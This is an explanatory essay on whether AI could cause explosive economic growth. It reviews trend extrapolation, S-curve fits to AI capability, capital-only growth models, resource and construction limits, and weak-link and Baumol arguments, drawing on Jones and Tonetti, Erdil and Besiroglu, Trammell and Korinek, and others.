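Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, extends Yudkowsky's criticism of trend lines to a full growth model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. The model's parameters come from more than 40 years of data. Coey considers it a reasonable way to measure how much automation contributed to past growth, but argues that some of its supposedly deep parameters "may not really be invariant to AI progress" and that people who have watched AI improve over the past few years have little reason to accept its forecasts.

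One of Coey's examples is the model's idea production function, the equation for how fast new ideas arrive:

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ

R is spending on research, Q is the stock of existing ideas, and q is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much extra research spending helps. Doubling spending produces 41 percent more ideas if λ is 0.5 and 68 percent more if λ is 0.75. The exponent φ determines how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. Coey suggests that AI could raise λ by directing research toward more promising questions, and raise φ by making earlier work easier to find and combine.

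The essay also questions the model's structure. In the model, research improves all tasks in the same way, although firms would have strong reasons to aim it at whichever tasks were holding production back. The model also has no "digital workers", whose number could grow with investment.

These suggestions are sensible, and unlike a general appeal to novelty, they specify what would change and in which direction. But they don't include magnitudes, and the directions aren't certain. For example, λ might fall if thousands of AI systems learned from the same papers and pursued the same ideas. Coey admits that proposing extensions is much easier than building them, and quotes the economists' rule that "it takes a model to beat a model".

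### Why the trend might survive anyway

The first step of the argument is false as a general rule, because trends often outlast the causes that started them. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) showed that the cost of computing fell steadily through five successive technologies, although vacuum tubes and integrated circuits have little in common. US growth likewise stayed near 2 percent as the economy moved from steam to electricity and then to computers. When a trend survives this many changes, something may be sustaining it, even if nobody can identify what.

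A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post pointed out that engineers were already using computers to design new chips, so each generation involved more machine intelligence than the last. The doubling time still didn't get shorter, because each generation was also harder to design. Nobody had predicted that the two effects would balance. The commenter added that people who had planned for progress faster or slower than Moore's law had "come to grief", while those who just followed the graph had done well. Increasingly hard research problems could offset AI's contribution to research in the same way.

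Yudkowsky's side has a good reply, which is that people still did the work in all these tests. Engineers designed the vacuum tubes and the integrated circuits, and workers ran the steam engines and the computers. The trends survived changes of tools, but nobody has seen what happens when the people are replaced. This argument does not apply to AI that only assists people.

The defenders also object that a forecaster who can discard any parameter that AI might change can justify almost any growth rate, and can no longer use the past to find mistakes. Hanson has continued to press this point, and in *Vet Abstractions* his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they rely on unvetted concepts. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave a lot of room for error. His solution is to predict only the direction of change, which avoids false precision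 but leaves most questions about growth open. A prediction that growth will speed up is correct whether it rises to 3 percent or 300 percent, and without a date it can never be shown wrong.

### Kurzweil's missing growth

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil called economists' models "fundamentally flawed" because they assumed linear progress, although the projections he attacked assumed steady growth of 3.5 percent a year, which is exponential. He noted that US labor productivity had grown by 1.6 percent a year until 1994 and 2.4 percent after that, and had recently reached 5.3 percent in a single quarter. He wrote that the economy "wants" to grow faster than the 3.5 percent that the Federal Reserve considered safe, and that the underlying growth rate would double about every ten years. Starting from 3.5 percent in 2001, that means 7 percent in 2011 and 14 percent in 2021.

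*Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares Kurzweil's forecast with the data. Between 2002 and 2024, US growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil had also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but the worst recession since the 1930s began about seven years later.

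Writing on Econlib (2005), the economist Arnold Kling proposed a test of Kurzweil's ideas. If output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level, growth would have made problems such as the national debt trivial. A fivefold rise in 20 years requires growth of 8.4 percent a year. Even 3.5 percent a year would only have doubled output per person, and growth in the United States was slower than that.

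In a 2024 book that FAI quotes, Kurzweil acknowledged that measured productivity growth had slowed, but argued that GDP misses most of the value of smartphones and free online services. This argument has some merit, but it can't justify a forecast about GDP. As FAI points out, if GDP misses the benefits of AI in the same way, those benefits won't produce the tax revenue that would pay off government debts.

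Computing power kept growing at an enormous rate, but Kurzweil wrongly assumed that output would follow. His failed forecast doesn't refute the four-step argument, because people still did most of the work between 2002 and 2024, so the third step never came true. It does count against inferring from rapidly improving technology that the third step is already under way. In 2001, based on a few good years, Kurzweil wrote that productivity was just entering its "explosive phase".

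### Forecasts of flattening that failed

Some forecasters make the opposite mistake and expect a rising curve to level off too soon. They often appeal to the S-curve, or sigmoid, which rises exponentially, then slows as it approaches a ceiling. An epidemic follows one because eventually few people are left to infect. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential must end in something like an S-curve, but denies that knowing this helps to predict when.

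The formula for an S-curve explains why the early data are so little help:

level = L × e^(k(t − m)) / (1 + e^(k(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate, and m is the inflection point, the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling and begins to slow. Long before m, the denominator is almost exactly 1, so the curve is nearly an ordinary exponential. The S-curve falls below that exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 5 percent of the ceiling, the gap is 5 percent, which is too small to detect in most data.

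One of Alexander's examples is solar power. He reproduces a chart by A. E. Hoekstra of successive projections from the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. Each year the forecasters expected the growth in new installations to level off, but it continued. United Nations demographers made a similar mistake about countries with falling birth rates, repeatedly predicting that the decline would soon slow.

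Alexander's favorite case concerns AI. The research group METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) defines a system's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the system is predicted to complete half the time. METR had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the same measurements. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, but the next model released had a longer time horizon than their curve predicted.

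Alexander is a little unfair to Ge and colleagues, who wrote that they weren't offering a rigorous forecast, that continued exponential growth was plausible, and that data alone couldn't rule out either curve. Their S-curve fit the past much better by their measure, with an average squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted their curve to minimize that error, which gives the most weight to the few longest horizons, while METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. The post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* similarly finds that four reasonable curves fit METR's measurements about equally well but give very different forecasts.

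Ge and colleagues also propose a reason for a slowdown. They treat AI capability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step. Each follows its own S-curve, and reasoning took off just as the basic models began to level off. Total capability can keep growing exponentially as long as new technologies keep arriving. Kurzweil made the same observation in 2001 about successive S-curves in computing. So even if today's methods are sure to level off, forecasting total capability requires knowing whether another breakthrough is coming. Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field.

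For anyone without such knowledge, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Rapid AI progress has lasted about seven years, so by this rule it should continue for about seven more, with a 22 percent chance of ending within two. The same calculation gives only about a 9 percent chance that US growth, after 150 years at 2 percent, will depart from that trend within 15 years. The two predictions are compatible, since AI capability can rise steeply without changing the growth rate of GDP.

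Kurzweil and the solar forecasters expected opposite kinds of break, and in both cases extending the measured series would have worked better. These cases support trusting trends less than they seem to, because Alexander chose them for being famous mistakes. Other trends did break. Airspeed records stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, and the rapid growth in individual processors' speed ended around 2004. Alexander thinks good engineers and economists could have predicted the end of the airspeed trend from the limits of the engines and the lack of any reason to pay for better ones.

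### Which of the curves the argument defeats

The argument rules out treating the trend line as a limit on growth. Growth of 2 percent a year, for however many years, can't prove that an economy with machine workers and machine researchers must also grow at 2 percent. The line can still be used as a default forecast, because the argument doesn't apply until AI can replace people on a large scale. A forecaster who doesn't expect that before 2060 can consistently use the old trend until then.

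Models fitted to past data become less reliable, and how much less depends on the parameter. The measured ease of replacing workers with machines could change a great deal, but the rate at which buildings wear out probably won't. Anyone who objects to a fitted model therefore has to name the parameter and explain why it would change, as Coey does for λ and φ. Otherwise the old estimate is still the best available.

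Rejecting a curve fitted to past growth leaves the equations of growth theory intact. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that even small increasing returns, where doubling every input more than doubles output, tend to produce radical growth. People who expect an explosion need these equations to make their case, as well as estimates of how completely machines can replace people and how quickly firms can build those machines, though they sometimes dismiss economics along with the trend line.

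## Machines that replace workers: growth through capital alone

The simplest argument for much faster growth assumes no inventions beyond AI and robots that can do people's work. The economy keeps building more of these machines. Its growth rate would depend on what they cost, how quickly they wear out and how much of its output the economy invests.

### Why capital can't sustain growth today

A production function is an equation for how much an economy can make with a given amount of each input. The most common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

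output = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labor, and A is the level of technology. In competitive markets the exponent α equals capital's share of income, so it is about 0.4 in the United States. Doubling both capital and labor doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 32 percent, because the same workers have to operate twice as many machines. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

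The Solow model adds saving. Each year the economy invests a fraction s of its output, and a fraction δ of its capital wears out:

growth rate of capital = s / (capital-output ratio) − δ

The capital-output ratio is the value of all capital divided by a year's output. With saving of 20 percent, a ratio of 2.5 and depreciation of 5 percent, capital grows by 3 percent a year. If the number of workers and the technology stay the same, output grows more slowly than capital, so the ratio rises. At a ratio of 4, investment only replaces what wears out, and growth stops with output about 37 percent above its starting level. A higher saving rate would raise that final level, but growth would still stop. Lasting growth in output per person therefore has to come from technology.

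### How easily machines can replace workers

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital, firms use σ percent more capital per worker. The Cobb-Douglas function has a σ of 1, and a more general function allows other values:

output = A × [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

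Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of capital, labor and output, and workers receive 60 percent of income. Its capital then grows 100-fold while the number of workers stays the same.

| σ | Output | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 99% |
| 1 | 6.3 | 60% |
| 2 | 21 | 13% |
| Perfect substitutes | 41 | 1.5% |

With a σ of 0.5, even infinite capital could not raise output above 1.7, because there aren't enough people to do the work that machines can't. The shortage also raises wages, so labor receives nearly all the income. With a σ above 1, capital can raise output without limit, and labor's share of income shrinks.

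*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a review that puts σ for capital and labor in the United States between 0.45 and 0.87. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman have claimed that σ is already above 1, but Trammell and Korinek find no sign of this in data up to 2025 and call the claim controversial. If σ is below 1, as the consensus holds, explosive growth through capital alone requires AI to raise it above 1.

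### Output in proportion to capital

If machines can do everything that people can, Trammell and Korinek write the production function as

output = A × K + B × L

Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. As machines accumulate, the contribution of human labor becomes negligible, which leaves output = A × K, known as the AK model. Doubling capital now doubles output, so the capital-output ratio stays constant and growth doesn't fade:

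growth rate of output = s / (capital-output ratio) − δ

| Saving rate | Capital-output ratio | Depreciation | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 5% | 3% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 5% | 8% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 5% | 22% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 25% | 2% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 25% | 55% |

The economy in the first row has automated everything and still grows by only 3 percent a year, about the world's average since 1900. Full automation allows growth to continue without more workers or better technology, but it doesn't determine the rate. Saving more raises the rate, but people also want to consume, which limits how much they save. The largest increases in growth come from machines that cost little compared with what they produce each year.

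Growth also depends on how long capital lasts. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that an AI chip runs for three years. If most capital wore out or became obsolete after about four years, the economy that would otherwise grow by 22 percent a year would grow by 2 percent, unless the machines were also much cheaper.

With A fixed, growth in Trammell and Korinek's model is exponential, and it is rapid unless people save very little or machines reproduce slowly. If A rises, growth accelerates. The number of robots might double in one year and triple in the next, for example. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to concentrate on raising A once labor no longer limits production, because better machines would then be the most profitable to develop. Steady improvement in A makes the growth rate rise without limit, but output never becomes infinite at a finite date. Infinite output at a finite date requires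 a stronger feedback, such as machines that also do the research.

Labor's share of income falls to zero in almost all of these cases. In one exception, machines build other machines without human help, but producing consumer goods still requires people and follows a Cobb-Douglas function. Labor then keeps a constant share of income from consumer goods, and consumption grows at α times the growth rate of capital. If α is 0.4 and capital grows 22 percent a year, consumption grows about 9 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it requires σ to be exactly 1 for consumer goods.

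Total wages can rise even as labor's share of income falls. If that share dropped from 60 to 6 percent while output grew twentyfold, total wages would double. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as natives, wages stay the same once the economy has built enough equipment for the new workers. If their skills differ, natives' total wages rise. But wages can fall if investors buy robots instead of equipment for workers, or if people and robots compete for scarce land.

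If a machine that can do all human work is possible at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make it worth building, even without a sudden leap in AI. This gives a reason to expect growth to change at some point, but it doesn't help predict when.

### What the machines might cost

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap a "digital worker" would have to be. In their model, an economy divides its investment between ordinary capital and AI systems that can each do one person's job. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

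cost of one digital worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

They start from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations per second. Hardware that fast cost about $15,000 when they wrote, so a saving rate of 20 percent would be enough. If the brain does ten times as many calculations, which is also plausible, a digital worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces.

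The calculation leaves out robot bodies and assumes that hardware barely depreciates. With depreciation of about 30 percent a year, the required saving rate doubles to 40 percent. Falling hardware prices lower the required rate, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that prices halve about every two and a half years. The result depends on several uncertain numbers, but the condition will probably become easier to meet over time.

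Robots are the other large cost. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labor costing $30 an hour. It pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has a more cautious example in which a robot returns 200 percent a year and pays for itself in just under six months. These returns apply to the first robots. Later ones would take longer to pay for themselves, because the price of the work they do would fall as robots became common.

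To find how fast a whole economy of such machines could grow, Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each of 402 US industries buys from the others. Steelmaking, for example, needs ore and electricity, and power stations need steel. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer series on the subject, calculates the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest possible growth if labor is free and the economy reinvests all its output. With 2017 production methods, output would double about once a year. Doubling would take well under two years after allowing for construction delays, and 20 months if the economy reinvested only half its output.

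In the AK equation, an economy that doubles every year while reinvesting everything has a capital-output ratio of just under 1. That is much lower than the ratio in the first row of the table, presumably because Binder's economy mostly makes machinery, materials and energy, and few of the things people consume. Annual doubling is an upper limit on the growth of physical output, which Binder does not convert to GDP. If robots kept making goods cheaper, the same physical growth could add much less to GDP.

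The starting point is also low, because today's economy has few robots that can work without people. Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that robots able to build more robots might double in number in about a year. They note that the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

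### Epoch AI's GATE model

The research group Epoch AI combined many of these elements in *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy. Investment pays for chips and for research on chips and software, which together determine the supply of computing power. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, with more digital workers on each. These workers raise output, part of which funds more investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest so that people can consume as much as possible over time. As AI takes over the remaining tasks, the economy comes to resemble the AK model.

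GATE includes several brakes on growth. Tasks that AI can't yet do limit total output, land can be in fixed supply, and building quickly costs extra:

cost of adding I units of capital in a year = I + b × I² / (2K)

If b is two years, adding 10 percent to the capital stock costs 10 percent more than the normal price, and adding 50 percent costs 50 percent more.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent a year when it has automated around 50 to 70 percent. They then made three pessimistic assumptions: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors see an even chance that automation will never pass 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when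 AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, and became explosive around full automation.

The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. That is fifty times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so getting machines that could do their jobs even a few years sooner would be worth a huge sum. With the changes to research benefits and investors' beliefs, the figure is still about 15 percent of output.

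Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they admit that investors may see flaws in the model. The second explanation deserves more weight than they give it, because GATE's default forecast for 2027 is 23 percent growth, which they consider extremely unlikely. That growth depends partly on the model's enormous investment, so doubts about the growth forecast also apply to the investment.

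Skeptics point out that GATE has no robots, no separate treatment of manual work and no delays while firms adopt AI. It also has no wages or interest rates that economists could compare with real ones. Some AI researchers consider it too conservative because it holds technology outside AI constant, which excludes any discoveries AI might make in fields such as medicine or materials. GATE is most useful for showing that partial automation can raise growth substantially if investment responds, but it gives little guidance on when that would happen.

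### Land, energy and construction

Samuel Hammond replied to Erdil and Besiroglu in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He objects that the AK model rests on a "knife edge", because growth continues forever only if the exponent on capital is exactly 1. If the exponent is even slightly lower, capital has diminishing returns. A fixed supply of land is one reason to expect a lower exponent.

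Hammond is right about the very long run, but growth over the next few decades depends on how far below 1 the exponent on capital is. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at less than 5 percent, which suggests an exponent of about 0.95. With that exponent, growth in the 22 percent example would still be 16 percent a year after capital had grown a hundredfold. With today's exponent of 0.4, capital would stop growing long before it reached that size. Technology also has a larger effect when machines make up most of the inputs. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, long-run growth is 1.5 percent a year with a capital share of one third, but 20 percent with a share of 95 percent.

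That 5 percent share is reassuring only if machines can replace scarce resources fairly easily. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates often show energy is hard to replace this way over short periods but easier over long ones. If resources remained hard to replace, their share of income would rise until they limited growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that output could grow roughly a hundredfold before energy and land ran short, even if resource use grew as fast as output. The sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1,000 times the energy that people use, and built-up land covers only about 1.5 million of 100 million habitable square kilometers. A hundredfold increase would take about 18 years at 30 percent annual growth, so these limits would eventually end explosive growth but don't prevent it from starting.

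How quickly people can develop those resources matters sooner. *The AI Industrial Explosion* identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck, and Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time. Cheap oil would run short after output had grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Other minerals matter less, because mining is only about 1 percent of output and even large cost increases would do little to slow the rest of the economy.

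Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that construction delays would not prevent explosive growth if the world could expand its physical capital by 30 percent a year. China's economy has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached 15, so the world would need to double that peak rate, with help from AI. Hammond answers that China started from a much lower base. China could also buy machines and copy methods from richer countries, which the world as a whole cannot do. But this objection is weaker against Binder's scenario, in which robots build more copies of existing factories.

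### Robots and training data

Labor limits output until machines do both physical and office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) starts from the observation that perception and movement are much harder for computers than logic. In a numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much computing as cognitive work, and the world's computing power grows by 22 percent a year. AI takes over the cognitive work after about 12 years, and labor's share of income falls to half. People continue to do the physical work for about 92 years.

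The delay is that long only if computing grows slowly. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. If that continued, which it may not, the wait would be 22 years. Bara's equation also gives growth of about 10 percent a year while people still do all the physical work, because it sets σ between the two kinds of work at 1. With a lower σ, the work people still do would hold growth back far more.

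Binder thinks control software has been the main obstacle to physical automation. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled work when something intelligent controls them. But Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to improve more slowly than AI chips and software, and *The Industrial Explosion* adds that robots take longer to build more robots than AI takes to improve AI.

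Training data could be another constraint. AI systems may have to learn many jobs from records of people doing them, and those records accumulate only as firms do the work. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model this process in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, if capital is fixed, automation may be quick at first but eventually slows, and each halving of the share of tasks that people do takes longer than the last. If the economy can build more capital, growth becomes explosive and wages stagnate. A shortage of data would therefore delay automation, but it wouldn't necessarily keep growth low.

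### Regulation

Governments could restrict the training of large AI systems, ban AI from jobs in courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to deny developers data. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the economic and military rewards of AI would tempt every government to relax them and cheaper training would make them harder to enforce. Binder similarly argues that if one US state bans the robots, investors will build them in another.

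Their historical example is England, which banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out of the country anyway, and Parliament repealed the bans by the 1840s. This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology from foreigners who want it. It is much weaker evidence on whether countries can restrict a technology at home, as many have done with nuclear power. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to resemble nuclear weapons more than nuclear power, because the incentives to have it are so strong. But explosive growth needs permits for many factories, mines and power stations, and local opposition can delay each one. Hammond doubts that present institutions could survive even a fraction of the pace that explosive growth requires.

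### Who would save, and who would buy

Growth also depends on how much the economy saves, because saving pays for new machines. With a capital-output ratio of 1.5 and depreciation of 5 percent, growth is 22 percent if the economy saves 40 percent of its output, but less than 2 percent if it saves 10 percent. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) separates two conditions. Machines must be able to reproduce themselves, and the income they generate must lead to enough saving to pay for more of them. Automation takes wages away from workers, who then save less, but it gives more income to owners of capital, who tend to save a larger share.

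If technology keeps making machines more productive, the return on investment keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving then can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. If machines don't become more productive, growth isn't guaranteed to accelerate.

Hammond also objects that demand would fall short. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. He compares the result to China's empty cities, and he doubts that people's appetite for goods is unlimited. This objection applies to an economy that reinvests everything forever. An economy that saves 40 percent of its income still consumes the other 60 percent, and that consumption grows as fast as output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living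 standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so output could double at least three times before demand for familiar goods runs out.

Hammond expects AI to produce a temporary, possibly dramatic rise in growth, and struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all human work, and they call any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low. Their definition requires only one year of growth above 30 percent, so both forecasts could be right if growth passed that rate only briefly.

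## Tasks that AI does not do: weak links

In the AK model, growth continues because machines can do every kind of work. If they can do almost every kind, the work left to people may hold back the whole economy. Charles Jones illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. The accident helped inspire Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of economic development, as Conversable Economist recounts. Growth economists now call a task a "weak link" if it is essential to production and improves slowly.

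Coey thinks economists and AI optimists disagree about growth largely because economists take weak links seriously. Even if machines became infinitely good at some tasks, the economy might become only a little richer, so the argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling.

### What infinite productivity is worth

The task model treats output as a combination of many tasks:

output^ρ = a₁ × task₁^ρ + a₂ × task₂^ρ + …, where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

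Here task₁ is how much of the first task gets done, and a₁ is its importance. Either a person or a machine does each task, whichever is cheaper. The elasticity σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so a task's term shrinks toward zero as more of the task gets done. Output rises as the term shrinks, but once the term is almost zero, doing more of that task adds almost nothing to output.

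Suppose σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1, and the economy has three equally important tasks. It starts with one unit of each task and one unit of output. If machines make the first task infinitely plentiful, its term disappears, so 1/output = 1/3 + 1/3 and output is 1.5. If they made it only ten times as plentiful, output would still rise to 1.43.

In competitive markets, each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of national income. Making a share s of the economy infinitely productive therefore removes a fraction s of the sum:

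new output^ρ = (1 − s) × old output^ρ

Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives the size of the gain:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), whose model Coey criticizes, applies this formula to software and to cognitive work. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy. For cognitive work, s is one third, because workers receive about two thirds of GDP by Jones and Tonetti's measure, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. The table shows output as a multiple of today's output.

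| Infinitely productive share of the economy | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2%) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (one third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, infinite software would make the country less than 1 percent richer, and infinitely productive cognitive work would make it 19 percent richer (they print 18, but the formula gives 19). If the 19 percent gain took a decade, it would add less than 2 percentage points to annual growth. Conversable Economist reports an example from Jones's 2026 article in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP also rises by 19 percent, which is what the formula gives for a σ of 0.2.

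Jones concludes that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Even if 95 percent of the economy became infinitely productive, output would be only 3.6 times today's, which spread over 30 years is growth of 4.4 percent a year. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5 percent. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such work include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom.

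The formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, which assumes that people whose work machines take over do nothing afterwards. If the displaced cognitive workers all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the labor on those tasks would double. With a σ of 0.3, output would then rise by 48 percent instead of 19.

In the 95 percent case, the difference is much larger. If the last 5 percent were all human work and everyone now employed moved into it, those tasks would have about twelve times as much labor, and output would rise about 43-fold instead of 3.6-fold. These are upper limits, because many programmers, for example, would be poor electricians. The table's numbers are so small partly because they exclude any work by displaced workers. Jones and Tonetti's full simulations do let workers move between tasks.

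### Baumol's cost disease and steady growth

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while many services grow. A school has to pay teachers enough to keep them from taking other jobs, even though a lesson takes as long as it used to. Schooling therefore becomes more expensive relative to food or televisions. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

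Growth slows when fast-growing industries become a smaller share of the economy. If half the economy grows by 10 percent a year and the other half by 1 percent, the total grows by 5.5 percent. If the faster part's share falls to a tenth, the total grows by only 1.9 percent, even though neither part has slowed down.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, used this idea to explain how automation could continue for two centuries without raising the growth rate. An earlier model by Joseph Zeira had set σ at 1, which gives

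long-run growth of output per person = g / (1 − α)

where g is the growth rate of technology and α is the share of tasks that machines do, which is also capital's share of income. If g is 1.2 percent, growth rises from 1.8 percent when machines do a third of the tasks to 2.4 percent when they do half. A century of automation should therefore have raised both growth and capital's share of income, which contradicts Kaldor's regularities.

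With σ below 1, automation has two opposing effects on capital's share. Machines take over more tasks, which raises it. They also make the tasks they already do cheaper, and because people buy only a little more of those, spending on them falls. Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, call this a "tug of war". (This Jones is Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's study and also worked with Aghion.)

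Aghion and colleagues give an example in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth is steady, capital's share settles at about one third, and workers still receive two thirds of income when they do almost none of the tasks. If nothing else improves and investment keeps up, the growth rate in this example is

growth of output per person = x / (1 − σ)

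where x is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With a σ of 0.3, growth of 2 percent a year requires an x of 1.4 percent. Growth of 10 percent requires 7 percent, and growth of 30 percent requires 21 percent.

Weak links alone don't keep growth at 2 percent. Growth also depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks, and that pace is an assumption in the example. Aghion and colleagues write that economists don't yet know enough about automation to say whether the effect of new automation should outweigh that of falling prices.

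### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti try to measure that pace. They use official data on output, inputs and incomes for the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023 and agriculture from 1950 to 2021. For computers, motor vehicles, retail and software, their data run from 1987 to 2017.

In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes cheaper than a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The benefit comes later, as the machine keeps improving faster than a person would have:

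TFP growth = baseline + capital's share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline is people's own improvement at their tasks, plus any other source of productivity growth.

Separating these terms requires an assumption about which tasks firms automate. Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labor, on average, as the other tasks people still do. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for computers is often hard for people, which suggests that machines should tend to take over tasks that people spend a lot of time on.

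They also need to know how many tasks machines did in each decade, which no statistical agency records. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool after considering hiring research assistants to read through each industry's history. They had it list 100 or more essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and estimate how far firms had automated each one at ten-year intervals. The average task in private business went from 33 percent automated in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

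Labor's effective productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year. As machines took over tasks, workers concentrated on fewer of them, which accounts for about 2.4 percentage points (1.7 / 0.7) with a σ of 0.3. That leaves baseline growth of about −0.1 percent, so essentially all of the 1.2 percent annual growth in TFP must have come from machines. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

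Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. The tasks they already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 percent. Further improvements would then have added little to growth, and TFP growth would have been 87 percent lower.

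The next table shows how these results change with σ, and with an automation rate half as high as ChatGPT's estimate. The first two rows show the losses if automation stops in 1950, and the other rows show the losses if it stops in 1987. The losses and machines' leads over people are both minimum estimates, and the leads are in percentage points a year.

| Sector | TFP growth lost, σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | Machines' lead, σ = 0.3 | Same, half the automation rate |
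|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 57% | 87% | 134% | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Agriculture | 22% | 28% | 39% | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Computers | 14% | 20% | 30% | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| Motor vehicles | 48% | 57% | 74% | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Retail | 37% | 50% | 73% | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Software | 25% | 50% | 95% | 3.8 | −1.0 |

A loss above 100 percent means productivity would have fallen. For private business, automation explains most of TFP growth at any of these values of σ. The result is much more sensitive to errors in the automation rate. If ChatGPT's estimate is twice the true rate, machines' minimum lead in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the data no longer show that machines improved much faster than people.

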